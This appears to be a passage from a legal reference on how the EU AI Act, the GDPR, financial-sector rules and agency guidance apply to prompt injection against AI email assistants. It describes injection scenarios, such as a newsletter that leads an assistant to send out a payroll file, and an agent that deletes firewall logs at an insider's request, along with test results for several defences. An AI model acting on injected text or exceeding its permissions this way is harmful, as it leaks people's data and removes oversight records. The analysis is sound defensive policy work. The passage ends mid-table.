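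The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital parts, already offered a second way to show compliance with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The Omnibus repeated this option in the AI Act to make it easier to find. A high-risk system covered by both laws counts as meeting the Article 15 requirements if it meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. According to the recitals, this applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's formal declaration covers those requirements. A regulator would need to check that the declaration deals with attacks on the model as well as ordinary software flaws.

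### The GDPR's security duty

The AI Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in place. The GDPR applies whenever the email assistant handles personal data, which almost every mailbox contains, whether or not the system is high-risk. The firm is normally the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The assistant's provider is normally a *processor* if it handles the data on the firm's behalf.

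Article 32 requires both of them to take technical and organisational measures, such as encryption and regular testing, to make security appropriate to the risk. They must consider the state of the art, the cost, the nature of the processing and the harm people could suffer. They must also consider accidental or unlawful loss, alteration and disclosure of data. This wording covers what happened to the payroll file, whichever method the attacker used, as well as the supplier's innocent invoice.

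In a 2023 judgment about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that unauthorised disclosure is not enough to show that a controller's measures were inadequate under Article 32, but that the controller must prove they were appropriate. After a leak, the firm would therefore need evidence from before the attack, such as test results and a reasoned decision about which permissions the assistant needed.

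Where the law refers to the "state of the art", public advice becomes more important as it accumulates. In December 2025, David C advised reducing a model's privileges while it processes untrusted text. That advice doesn't bind anyone in the EU, but a firm that a year later let its assistant read outside mail and send payroll data without approval would have trouble explaining why it had not considered such a limit.

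### Extra duties for financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and many other financial companies since January 2025. They must identify the risks in their computer systems, limit access to what approved tasks require, and test systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year. They remain fully responsible for complying when an outside supplier provides the technology.

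The yearly test might not include the email assistant if staff use it only for summaries. Connecting it to a payments system would strengthen the case for including it. The Act doesn't mention prompt injection, so a tester could try stolen passwords and unpatched software without sending the assistant a hostile email. The company would then have to use its own risk assessment to decide whether that test was enough.

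New York has a similar rule, 23 NYCRR Part 500, for the banks, insurers and other companies that its Department of Financial Services licenses, with exemptions for some smaller ones. It requires risk assessments, yearly penetration tests (simulated attacks), checks on suppliers, and controls against malicious code, including email filtering. Companies must reassess their risks at least annually and whenever a change in technology materially alters them. Giving an assistant access to every employee's mailbox could be such a change.

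Two of these duties are awkward to apply to prompt injection. A polite sentence asking for the payroll file isn't malicious code in the usual sense, and an ordinary email filter is unlikely to block it. The rule also limits each user to the information their job requires. A payroll clerk needs the payroll file, so an assistant with the clerk's permissions may formally satisfy this duty. The assistant doesn't need the file to summarise a newsletter, but the rule sets limits by the person's job, not by each task the assistant performs for them.

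In October 2024 the department sent companies a letter about the risks of AI. The letter explains how the existing rule applies and adds no new requirements. Much of it concerns the theft of data from AI systems, weaknesses at suppliers, and criminals who use AI, for example to imitate a manager's voice. It suggests that companies using AI products consider monitoring for unusual queries that may be attempts to extract confidential information. This could reveal a direct injection, but monitoring users' queries would not reveal the newsletter attack, because the employee only asks for a summary of unread mail.

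### Why state frontier-AI laws rarely reach deployers

The frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois apply mainly to developers of the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers those who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The Act's threshold for such a risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also regulates large developers.

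A firm that buys access to a model hasn't trained one, and the theft of a payroll file is far below California's threshold. These laws set no rules on which mailboxes the firm may connect to the model, but they could help it indirectly if they lead a developer to publish more about its model's weaknesses.

### One attack under the AI Act and the GDPR

The two EU laws divide responsibility differently. Suppose that in 2028 the firm screens job applications with an assistant its provider sells for that purpose, and the older-systems exception doesn't apply. An applicant hides an instruction in a CV that makes the assistant send other candidates' files to an outside address.

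Under the AI Act, the provider has to show that the assistant was appropriately resilient, and the firm has to show that it followed the instructions, supervised the assistant and kept its logs. Under the GDPR, the firm has to justify its own security measures, including the decision to let a screening assistant send mail at all. The provider has its own security duty if it was processing the files for the firm. Different facts would change these answers:

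| Changed fact | AI Act | GDPR Article 32 |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant only summarises general mail | Articles 15 and 26 probably don't apply | Still applies to personal data in the mail |
| An employee typed the instruction | Unclear whether the employee is an "unauthorised third party" | Still applies; the firm must also control how staff use personal data |
| The applicant meant no harm | Article 15(4) fits better than 15(5) | Still applies, because it covers accidents |
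| The line only moved the applicant to the top of the shortlist | Still within Article 15(5), because the output changed | Less clear; depends on whether the score counts as altered personal data |
| The firm ignored an instruction to disable sending | The firm has probably broken Article 26 | The firm will find it harder to defend its measures |

No entry in the table depends on whether the hidden line claimed authority or imitated a system message, though those details could help show whether the provider had prepared for a well-known type of attack. The sender, the intent and the effect matter more, and the minimum record proposed earlier covers all three. That record has no field for the provider's instructions or for whether the system is high-risk, so a firm subject to the AI Act should add both.

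### Does broad wording help or hurt?

Broadly worded laws continue to apply as attacks change. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, six years before security researchers coined the term "prompt injection", yet its Article 32 covers the payroll attack without amendment. US regulators likewise used general duties of reasonable security against companies that had failed to prevent SQL injection. A law that named prompt injection would have to define it, and each definition in the existing frameworks leaves out cases that another includes. Article 15 shows the risk of being specific on a small scale, since its list has become outdated faster than the general sentence before it.

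But a firm can't derive a test plan from the word "appropriate". It might buy an email filter, restrict the assistant's permissions or stop using the assistant, and learn only after an incident whether a regulator thinks it did enough. Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in the AI Act's provisions and hope their analysis will inform the standards that supply the missing detail. The Omnibus is stronger evidence that the uncertainty causes problems. In it, EU lawmakers postponed the Annex III duties by 16 months, partly because the standards and guidance that companies needed were late.

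The better arrangement is probably a broad duty in the statute, supported by a more specific document that experts can revise. The EU is building this for providers of high-risk systems. A firm that deploys an ordinary email assistant will have less to rely on. It can follow the draft standard, whose introduction allows for use outside the high-risk category, but doing so would not create a presumption that it had met Article 32 of the GDPR.

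## Official guidance and standards that name prompt injection

A firm with an ordinary email assistant will find little detail about prompt injection in the law, but several public bodies have published advice that names it. Some define the term, while others list it as a threat to consider, set out what to test, or recommend particular defences. This advice is not law, but a contract can make it binding, and a regulator can refer to it when judging whether a firm's security was "appropriate".

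Ireland's national cyber agency (NCSC-IE) reports in *Secure AI Adoption* (2026) that public bodies wanted practical guidance from the agency, and that security worries were one of the main barriers to their use of AI.

### The UK National Cyber Security Centre's paper

David C wrote his December 2025 paper after noticing that many security professionals experienced in web applications assume prompt injection works like SQL injection. He calls the comparison dangerous because it can undermine their defences. The fix for SQL injection keeps data separate from commands, and several other old flaws have similar fixes. Some ARM processors, for example, can tag areas of memory by purpose and enforce the distinction. People who expect an equivalent fix for language models might connect an assistant to a payroll folder now and plan to secure it later, or buy a product that claims to solve the problem.

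Companies are now building generative AI into most applications, and he worries that prompt injection may cause a wave of breaches like the one from SQL injection if they don't design for it from the start. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had defences. Better defaults made the attack rare only after a decade of leaks.

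His advice to designers has four parts:

- *Awareness.* Developers need to know that this type of flaw exists. Security teams and the managers responsible for the risk need to know that no product will remove it.
- *Design.* Ordinary software should limit what the system can do, as in the rule about lowering a model's privileges to match the source of the text.
- *Making attacks harder.* Developers can mark outside text as data, for instance by enclosing it in tags. He cites research by Microsoft that found such marking makes injection harder. He warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases and against vendors who claim to "stop" prompt injection.
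- *Monitoring.* Logs should hold enough to reveal suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and every tool call. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may be an early sign of one.

The last point is useful to the firm with the email assistant. If the assistant tried and failed to open the payroll file while summarising three newsletters from the same supplier, nothing would have leaked, but someone should still check the newsletters.

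The paper is a signed blog post for security professionals. The writer presents its most important claim, that language models are "inherently confusable", as his own argument. The post doesn't specify which tools count as privileged or how long to keep logs. A deployer can therefore show that it took the advice into account, but an auditor has no list of requirements to check the deployer against.

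### Shared definitions

Some public bodies mainly want to establish a shared vocabulary. This is NIST's aim for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, whose intended readers include people who build, deploy and govern AI systems. NIST plans to update the taxonomy every year, so anyone who borrows a definition from it should name the edition.

The US Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* announces a shared AI lexicon and a risk management framework for financial companies. According to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*, a public-private group developed both, with members from a Treasury committee and a non-profit council for the financial industry.

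The law firm ZwillGen says the lexicon gives companies a common starting point for terms including "prompt injection". The firm suggests that common definitions could reduce ambiguity in supplier questionnaires, service descriptions, audit clauses and incident reports. For example, a bank choosing between three email assistants could attach the definition to the question "Have you tested for prompt injection?" so that all three suppliers answer the same question.

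ZwillGen explains that using the lexicon is optional and that it does not control how anyone interprets a law, a supervisor's statement or a private contract. Readers are also not supposed to treat it as the Treasury's official view. ZwillGen advises companies to resist any argument that a definition in the lexicon sets a binding standard of care. A bank that wanted the definition to bind its supplier would have to write it into their contract.

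The draft European standard for the AI Act, prEN 18282, could eventually matter more to a provider in the EU than the American definitions, because following it would create a presumption of conformity with the Act's requirements that it covers. A firm that copies the draft's definitions of direct and indirect injection into a contract should check them against the published version when it appears.

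### Lists of threats to consider

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out thirteen principles for securing an AI system, from design to disposal. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but the code is voluntary, so its requirements bind only organisations that choose to follow it. In a 2024 government consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan.

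ETSI used the code as the basis for TS 104 223, published in April 2025, and then for a full European Standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI adopted the European Standard on 8 December 2025, the day David C's paper appeared. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standards. Companies can still choose whether to follow the European Standard.

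Both documents address deployers as "system operators", meaning organisations responsible for putting an AI system into their own infrastructure. ETSI notes that system operators can be deployers under the AI Act, or providers if they change the system. The term also covers a business that installs or runs a system for a client under contract. Both the firm and its IT contractor could therefore be system operators of the same email assistant, and their contract should specify who does what.

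The introductions to the UK code and the ETSI standard name indirect prompt injection as one of the risks that set AI apart from other software. ETSI's standard then neither defines the term nor uses it again. Its provision on threat modelling, the process of working out how someone might attack a system, gives three examples:

- *Data poisoning*, which is also on the AI Act's list.
- *Model inversion*, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to infer sensitive information about its training data.
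- *Membership inference*, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data.

None of these three examples describes the newsletter attack, which doesn't involve training data. The words "such as" show that the list is not exhaustive, and a more general provision requires developers and system operators to make systems withstand "adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which fits the newsletter. "Unexpected inputs" would also cover the supplier's innocent request to forward an invoice. The standard therefore covers both cases, but a firm that used the three examples as its checklist would miss them.

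The publicity for the standard is more specific than its requirements. A January 2026 notice on Wired-Gov, which carries UK government notices, says the standard tackles high-risk threats, including indirect prompt injection. The standard covers indirect prompt injection only through its general provision. The notice also says the government will soon update the UK code to match the standard.

A more detailed companion document, ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists prompt injection and excessive agency among the most common threats. For complete taxonomies, it refers readers to ATLAS, NIST and the AI Exchange, an OWASP project separate from the Top 10. The UK government has also named prompt injection in guidance for its own departments. Simon Willison's page *Prompt Injection* reproduces a minister's written answer to a question from October 2024. The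 minister said that the government's generative AI framework specifically includes prompt injection, and that officials had assessed the risk from material from outside government.

The newest text in this group is the guidance on AI agents that the Australian Signals Directorate published with five other agencies. CISA (2026), the US cyber agency and one of the six, announced it on 1 May. The agencies give the example of a phishing email whose malicious instructions cause an agent monitoring the mailbox to download malware, and they explain that a web search can bring an indirect injection into the model's input. They don't formally define prompt injection.

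Another of the agencies' scenarios is harder to classify. An insider asks an agent that installs security patches to apply one and, in the same message, to "clean up the firewall logs". The insider isn't in the IT group, but the agent deletes the logs because it has permission to. The agencies list this under "behaviour risks" and don't call it prompt injection. The request would be a direct prompt injection if the operator had told the agent to install patches and do nothing else. Without that instruction, the fault would lie entirely in the agent's permissions. A firm recording the case from the guidance alone wouldn't know which label to use.

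The agencies tell organisations to base their threat modelling on current taxonomies such as ATLAS and OWASP's, and they call for shared threat taxonomies across industries. They also warn that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 Top 10 focus on language models' weaknesses and may miss attacks unique to agents. This warning is a little unfair to OWASP, which had released a separate list for agents five months earlier. The agencies include that list only in their further reading.

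### What the texts require firms to test

ETSI's standard has three testing requirements relevant to the email assistant. The developer must put every system it releases through a security assessment. The firm must test the assistant before deploying it, with the developer's support. Anyone who intends to use a released model must rerun its evaluations. ETSI also recommends that testers be independent and have skills relevant to the system, and that developers share their findings with system operators.

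ETSI also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests. The recommendation is clearer than the AI Act about what should happen when a provider replaces the language model inside an assistant. A firm that follows ETSI can reasonably ask its provider for new test results after a major update.

None of these provisions mentions prompt injection. The closest one recommends that developers check that a model's outputs don't give system operators or users "unintended influence over the system". Such influence resembles direct injection. The recommendation doesn't cover influence by a stranger who emails someone, although indirect injection is the only kind the standard's introduction names. The firm could satisfy the testing provisions as written by testing the assistant thoroughly for faults and leaked training data, without ever sending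 it a hostile email.

ETSI's guide comes closer to a test for each threat. Under the guide, developers should use threat modelling to choose controls, document each standard control, and link it to specific test cases that check whether it works. A firm that chose input validation as its control against prompt injection would need test cases for input validation. Those tests would show whether the control works, but not whether the firm chose the right one. The guide doesn't cover how to verify that the provisions have been met, which ETSI covers in another document, TS 104 216.

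The six agencies recommend more demanding tests for agents. Testers should vary an agent's tools, access and level of autonomy, and repeat the evaluations throughout development. Once the agent is in use, its operators should commission security tests of agent-specific behaviour and check whether the agent can bypass filters and human approval. For the email assistant, this would mean repeating the attacks after the "send" function was switched on, because results from a version that could only summarise would not cover it.

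The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners consider it "nearly impossible" at present to validate an agent's security reliably, because a small change of wording can alter a test result, results differ between scenarios, and test conditions only partly resemble real use. That is a strong reason not to treat a good score as proof of safety, but it doesn't excuse a firm from testing, which can still reveal vulnerabilities that the firm can fix.

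### Defences matched to prompt injection

For a chatbot built on another company's language model, ETSI's guide gives input validation, which means checking that incoming data has an acceptable form, as a way to "prevent" prompt injection attacks. The word "prevent" is too strong. Validation works well on a field that should contain a date, because the software can reject anything else, but an email that politely asks for the payroll file is still a valid email. The software could remove hidden text from the supplier's newsletter, but the supplier could put the same request in plain view.

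The guide has other limits for a deployer of agents. It illustrates each provision with four kinds of organisation:

- one that builds a chatbot on someone else's model
- one that runs a fraud detection system
- one that develops and sells access to a large model
- a small one that develops an open model

None of the scenarios includes an assistant that reads emails from strangers and can also send files. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, the UK document on which ETSI based its guide, describes its scenarios as non-exhaustive, so the omission does not mean that such assistants need no further defences.

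The six agencies also recommend input validation, along with filters for prompt injection and analysis of the input's meaning. They say these measures partly reduce common risks, which is a more cautious claim than ETSI's. They also advise developers to give the model a clear order of priority among its instructions. All of these measures appear in the parts of the guidance intended mainly for developers, which operators may consult when choosing a product.

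The measures most likely to protect the payroll file are in the part for vendors and operators, where the agencies don't link them to prompt injection. An agent should have only the privileges its task requires. A person should approve any action where a mistake would be serious, including sending data out of the organisation's network. The people who design or operate the system should decide which actions need approval, because an injected prompt could persuade an agent that makes this decision not to ask. A deployer that searched the guidance for "prompt injection" would find the filters and instruction priorities, which its provider controls, and could miss the two measures it can apply itself.

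One of the agencies' suggestions is to have a second agent check new tasks against policy before the first agent carries them out. This fits poorly with David C's advice, because both agents might be misled by the newsletter if the second also relies on a language model. David C prefers safeguards that don't depend on a language model, such as a rule in the mail software that blocks attachments from the payroll folder. Adding a second agent to such a rule does less harm than replacing the rule with one, and the agencies themselves advise against relying on any single mechanism.

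ETSI's standard has no defence specifically for prompt injection, but two of its general requirements are relevant to it. Developers and system operators must give a system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and must assess the risk of those permissions. When developers identify a threat they cannot resolve, they must tell the system operator, which must tell the users. If David C is right that no one can fully prevent prompt injection, every provider of an email assistant that follows the standard would seem to have to warn its customers about it. ETSI recommends that the warning describe the risk, the possible effects and what to do about them. A firm that uses the assistant could then tell its staff that an email summary might contain a stranger's instructions and that they should report any summary that asks them to do something unexpected.

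A requirement to pass on warnings helps the firm show what its provider disclosed, and when. That could matter under the GDPR, where the firm has to prove that its security measures were appropriate. The requirement doesn't make the assistant harder to attack.

### The main texts compared

The table covers the texts that do more than define terms. It leaves out the UK code, which ETSI's standard closely follows, and prEN 18282, which is still a draft.

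| Text | Does it define prompt injection? | Does it cite an outside taxonomy? | Does it address deployers? | Does it match a measure to prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David C's paper | Yes, as a flaw in how developers build an application | Only OWASP's ranking, to show the importance of the risk | Yes, through advice to security teams and risk owners | Yes: limited privileges, marking of outside text, monitoring |
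| ETSI's standard | No | Yes: OWASP, ATLAS and NIST, as background | Yes, as "system operators" | No, only general measures that also apply |
| ETSI's guide | Yes, as an attack on a model | Yes: OWASP, ATLAS and NIST, for complete lists | Yes, as "system operators" | Yes: input validation and training |
| NIST AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues | Yes, both direct and indirect | It is itself a taxonomy | Yes, among its intended readers | Yes, through its index |
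| Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and partners | No, but it gives examples | Yes: OWASP and ATLAS | Yes, as "operators" | Yes: filters and instruction priorities, mainly for developers |

ETSI's standard is the only text in the table that an organisation can formally claim to meet. It is also the only one that neither defines prompt injection nor matches a measure to it. This may be deliberate, since a standard takes longer to revise than a guide, and it makes sense to keep broad duties in the standard and changing details in a guide. The arrangement fails if an auditor checks the standard without reading the guide.

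### Two meanings of "prompt injection"

ETSI's guide and David C's paper define prompt injection differently. ETSI defines it as an attacker exploiting a vulnerability in an AI model with prompts that produce unintended or harmful outputs. David C's opening definition describes a design mistake in which developers put their own instructions and untrusted content into one prompt, then treat the response as if a reliable boundary separated the two. Elsewhere in the paper, he also uses the term for the attack itself, writing of "prompt injection attacks".

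The definitions give different answers in three of these four cases. The answers are this reference's own reading.

| Case | ETSI's guide | David C's opening definition |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads outside mail and can send files without approval, but nobody has attacked it | No | Yes |
| The newsletter makes the assistant send the payroll file | Yes | Yes |
| A supplier's innocent request makes the assistant forward a confidential thread | No, because there is no attacker | Yes, because the design is the same |
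| A user coaxes forbidden content out of a model with no system prompt | Yes | No, because there are no developer's instructions in the prompt |

Suppose a customer's contract requires the firm to use ETSI's definition and to report every prompt injection, while the firm's own security policy follows David C's. Neither document is binding law, but the firm now has to satisfy both. It would need two records:

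1. A list of the places where the assistant mixes its instructions with text from outsiders and can act on the result. The firm should update this whenever someone connects a new mailbox or switches on a new tool.
2. A log of what happened, including accidents and attempts that failed, with a separate entry for whether there was an attacker.

The customer's report would come from the second record and include only cases with an attacker. The internal report would come mainly from the first. After a year without attacks, the firm could truthfully tell its customer that there had been no prompt injections and tell its board that it had one unresolved prompt injection problem. If someone quoted the customer's report to the board without its definition of prompt injection, the board might conclude that it was safe to give the assistant more permissions.

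Defining prompt injection as a vulnerability in the model also suggests that the organisation that trained the model should fix it, while defining it as a mistake in how an application handles the model's response suggests that whoever built the application should. The second definition is more useful for the payroll attack, because the firm and the assistant's provider can change what the assistant may send without waiting for a better model.

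This disagreement arose among people who worked closely together. According to the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), officials from DSIT and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed each draft of the UK guide that ETSI used. David C, who works at the centre, organised his own advice around the ETSI standard. Even when agencies cooperate, a term evidently won't have one meaning unless someone tests its definition on awkward cases before publishing it.

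### How far the official texts agree

Not all of these documents even distinguish direct from indirect injection. NIST and the draft European standard define both. ETSI's standard names only the indirect kind, and the definition in its guide doesn't separate the two. The six agencies refer to indirect injection but don't call the other kind "direct". None of these texts contradicts the distinction, so a regulator could adopt it without conflict, but it couldn't assume that every firm already records it.

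Beyond that split, the official texts share no common set of categories. ETSI and the six agencies leave the detail to OWASP and ATLAS, and ETSI also relies on NIST, so two firms could follow the same official advice and still keep records that don't match. None of the guidance from ETSI, the agencies or David C requires a firm to record whether an injection was hidden from the reader, left something in the assistant's memory or falsely claimed authority.

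The texts agree much more on what to do about prompt injection than on how to categorize it, so a regulator borrowing from them would find more support for common measures. ETSI, the six agencies and David C all recommend limiting permissions, logging what the system does and planning for the risk that remains after precautions. ETSI recommends that system operators be able to restore a "known good state", which would help after an attack on the assistant's memory. The agencies similarly advise developers to provide a way to return an agent to an earlier version.

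Some of this agreement reflects shared authorship. DSIT commissioned the UK guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect who also co-leads OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications, so the guide's frequent references to OWASP aren't independent evidence that OWASP's categories are the best ones. The National Cyber Security Centre helped review the guide, published David C's paper and co-wrote the joint guidance on agents. This overlap makes the advice more consistent for UK firms, but a mistake could also pass from one document to the next without anyone outside the group checking it.

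The citations also go out of date quickly. ETSI's standard of December 2025 cites the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, although NIST had published a newer edition nine months earlier. The joint guidance of May 2026 discusses OWASP's 2025 Top 10, which OWASP replaced that August. ETSI also classes its references to outside taxonomies as informative, so a firm can conform to the standard without using those taxonomies. A firm that uses them should record which edition it followed.

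## Writing a requirement around shared categories

A regulator drafting a rule on prompt injection can borrow from web security, where officials faced a similar problem with SQL injection twenty years ago. The payment-card industry named SQL injection in its rules. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) used laws that didn't mention the attack to take action against companies that had left their websites open to it.

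### SQL injection in the payment-card standard

Businesses that handle card payments must follow a security standard that the card companies impose through contracts. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2018) lists ten coding flaws for developers to avoid, starting with injection. Assessors must check that developers validate what users type and use parameterised queries, the dependable fix described earlier.

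According to a note above the list, the items matched best practice when the Council published them, but companies must follow current best practice as it changes. The note's examples of outside sources include the OWASP Guide and the CWE Top 25, a ranking of software weaknesses. A company's duties could therefore grow without any change to the standard.

Another requirement linked testing to the list and gave companies with public websites two options. A company could have specialists review its site for every flaw on the list, every year and after any change. It then had to correct what they found and have the site checked again. Alternatively, it could install a tool such as a web-application firewall, which inspects incoming traffic for attacks.

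The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) instead restates the list of attacks in its own words as five broad groups, introduced by "including but not limited to", and adds any flaw the company has ranked as high-risk. The requirement doesn't name OWASP, though OWASP's publications appear in the guidance beside it. The Council also states the intended outcome, that nobody can exploit the software through common attacks. A company may use its own method to meet that objective if it can show that the method works.

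The newer version of the rule, reproduced in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.4.1*, allowed a choice between a review and a firewall, but the review had to cover at least all the listed attacks. The consultancy BDO explains that a different requirement replaced this rule after 31 March 2025 and made the automated tool compulsory.

A regulator shouldn't copy either version for prompt injection. If the firm could choose between testing its email assistant and buying a filter, it would probably buy the filter, which would let through a polite email asking for the payroll file. The Council's list also applies only to software that a company writes or commissions for its own use, so a rule with the same scope wouldn't cover the assistant, which the firm bought.

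### The FTC complaints against Guess and Petco

Guess, a clothing company, told online customers that it kept their card details encrypted at all times and protected them with a firewall. In February 2002 a visitor used SQL injection to read card numbers from its database in plain text. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Guess?, Inc* (2003), describes SQL injection as one of the "commonly known or reasonably foreseeable attacks" to which the site was vulnerable.

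The FTC supported that description by noting that experts had warned about such attacks since at least 1997, a security organisation had offered free protective measures in 1998, and reports of successful attacks had begun in 2000. Guess had not tested its site for these weaknesses or taken reasonable steps to keep visitors out of the database.

The FTC (2005) used the same phrase in its complaint against Petco, a pet-supplies retailer. When it announced the settlement, the FTC alleged that Petco had failed to use "simple, readily available defenses" that would have blocked the attack. It later made a similar allegation against the retailer Life is Good, calling the missing defences "simple, free or low-cost", according to eWeek's *FTC Wags Finger at Retail Site for Weak Data Security*.

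These cases are weaker precedents than they first appear. The FTC accused Guess and Petco of breaking promises about security, so naming the attack helped show that the promises were false but didn't create a general duty to prevent SQL injection. Petco also settled without admitting it had broken the law. The settlement required it to set up a security programme, with an independent audit every two years.

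In January 2004 a contributor to the Secure Coding mailing list welcomed the action against both companies and claimed that the OWASP Top Ten was serving as evidence of a trade practice. The Guess complaint doesn't mention OWASP. A public list can help show that an attack was well known, but the FTC based its case against Guess on past warnings and free defences.

### The TalkTalk penalty

The ICO's case against TalkTalk, a British telecoms company, is closer to what a data-protection regulator would do about the payroll file. In October 2015 an attacker used SQL injection to reach the personal data of 156,959 customers, including the bank details of 15,656. The law required "appropriate technical and organisational measures", which is also the standard in Article 32 of the GDPR. The ICO's *TalkTalk cyber attack* describes SQL injection as a common attack that had been understood for more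 than ten years and had known defences. The ICO fined TalkTalk £400,000, its largest fine at the time.

TalkTalk had made other mistakes. The attacker came in through old web pages that TalkTalk had acquired with another business in 2009 and should have known about. Its database software had a bug that could have been fixed more than three and a half years earlier. Attackers had already used SQL injection against the site in July and September 2015, but nobody was monitoring the pages, so the company did nothing. The ICO took all of this into account when it set the fine.

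### Where the comparison fails

In the Guess and TalkTalk cases, the regulator could point to a well-known attack and a known defence that the company hadn't used. For prompt injection, a regulator could easily show that the attack is well known. OWASP has ranked it first in every edition of its list for language-model applications, and several governments have published warnings. A firm that connected an assistant to its mailboxes in 2026 couldn't plausibly claim that it hadn't been warned.

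The second part is harder because, as David C argues, prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query. In the NIST presentation *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) writes that AI algorithms come with no "information-theoretic security guarantees", meaning guarantees that would hold however much computing power an attacker had, and that some such guarantees have been proved impossible.

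The available defences can also make a product less useful. Chang and colleagues tried four of them on the 40 rewritten attacks described earlier, seven of which succeeded against an undefended agent:

- CaMeL separates planning from the reading of untrusted data. One attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 11 of the 40 user tasks.
- PromptArmor uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions. Three attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 36 tasks.
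- A detector based on DeBERTa, a small language model, also let three attacks succeed, and the agent completed 16 tasks.
- MELON compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's real task. Eight attacks succeeded, one more than with no defence.

With only 40 cases, small differences between these defences mean little. But none of the four stopped every attack, and CaMeL left many tasks unfinished. Parameterised queries, which protect against SQL injection, don't stop a shop from taking orders.

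A regulator therefore couldn't treat one successful injection as proof of negligence. It could ask why the firm let an assistant that read mail from strangers send payroll data without approval. The firm could have foreseen the risk, and switching off "send" or requiring approval is simple if the product has the setting. David C suggests monitoring failed tool calls, which are much like the attacks TalkTalk missed. A firm that had ignored several of them before a leak would have a weak defence.

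### Categories or outcomes

A rule can list the attacks a firm must deal with, or it can state the result the firm must achieve and leave the method open. A rule that states a result doesn't go out of date when attackers invent a new attack, and it lets the firm choose the cheapest effective measure.

The outcome has to be achievable, though. The card standard's objective is software that nobody can exploit through common attacks, which would be unrealistic for a language model. A firm could meet a requirement that no text from outside the firm can cause the assistant to send out payroll data without a person's approval, because ordinary software can block the sending whatever the model does.

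Categories are more useful for effects that software can't block as easily, such as a summary that misstates the total on an invoice, which no permission setting can prevent. The best a regulator can do is require tests, and the rule then has to say what to test for. A drafter can use both approaches, as the PCI Security Standards Council does, by specifying outcomes for actions and categories for tests.

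### A fixed edition or the latest one

A *fixed reference* cites one dated edition of a document. The firm knows what the rule requires, and a court can look up the exact text, but the edition goes out of date. When ETSI adopted its standard on AI security, the standard already cited an outdated edition of NIST's taxonomy.

A *moving reference* cites whatever edition is current, as the 2018 card standard did for best practice. It keeps up with new attacks, but a firm could break the rule overnight because a private group published a new list, without having had a chance to object. A regulator may not have the legal power to hand over its rule-making like this. If the rule used OWASP's numbers, its meaning could also change unintentionally, because OWASP renumbers risks when their ranks change.

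Despite NIST's plan to update its taxonomy yearly, Vassilev lists editions for 2023 and 2025 but none for 2024. If a rule had required firms to adopt each year's edition, they would have had nothing to adopt in 2024.

The most workable arrangement is to cite a fixed edition of the classification in an annex and let the regulator replace it by public notice after consultation. Firms would then need time to adapt to the new edition. The card industry allowed time for its recent changes, which were only recommended practice until the end of March 2025.

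### Citing a private list or restating it

Citing OWASP or MITRE saves the regulator work and connects the rule to explanations, examples and tools that security staff already use. It also ties the rule to definitions written for another purpose. For example, OWASP's 2025 entry includes accidental prompt injection, and a regulator might not want every accident to count as an attack.

If the regulator restates the categories, it controls their scope, and a small firm can read the whole duty in one place. But the regulator then has to maintain the text itself and may make mistakes that specialists would have caught. The card standard moved towards this approach between 2018 and 2024, keeping the outside sources as guidance.

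The same division would suit prompt injection. The rule would define the attacks' properties in its own words, and a separate crosswalk would list the matching identifiers. The crosswalk could use NIST's identifiers, since Vassilev expects the index to help companies build products that check compliance.

### What the firm must do about each category

Naming a category has little effect until the rule attaches a duty to it. Drafters have four main options, which they can combine:

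| Duty | What it is good for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the category | Cheap, and suits new or rare attacks | The firm writes "considered, low risk" and changes nothing |
| Apply a control | Easy to inspect; can limit damage even when an attack works | The rule may lock in a weak product, such as a filter |
| Test for the category | Can reveal weaknesses that a document hides | The firm chooses easy attacks or a harmless configuration |
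| Report results or incidents | Lets a regulator compare firms and notice new attacks | A firm that looks harder has more failures to report |

Even a detailed list of attacks can be verified without testing any defenses. To verify the list in the 2024 card standard, an assessor examines documents and interviews developers. This check shows whether the developers have methods for preventing injection, but not whether the methods work.

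A testing requirement also needs to specify what a company must do after a failed test. The 2018 card standard required companies to correct every flaw the review found. That rule would not work for prompt injection, because it may be impossible to make a model refuse every version of an attack. A regulator can instead require the company to reduce what the attack could do, or to explain in writing why it has accepted the remaining risk.

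### Dividing duties by control

A rule should give each duty to the organisation that can carry it out. Chang and colleagues don't discuss legal duties, so the division below is this reference's own, but the labels in their scheme that depend on the system are a helpful starting point. Within the options the product offers, the deployer decides most of what those labels depend on, such as which sources to trust and which tools to switch on.

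| Property of the attack | Main duty | What it involves for the email assistant |
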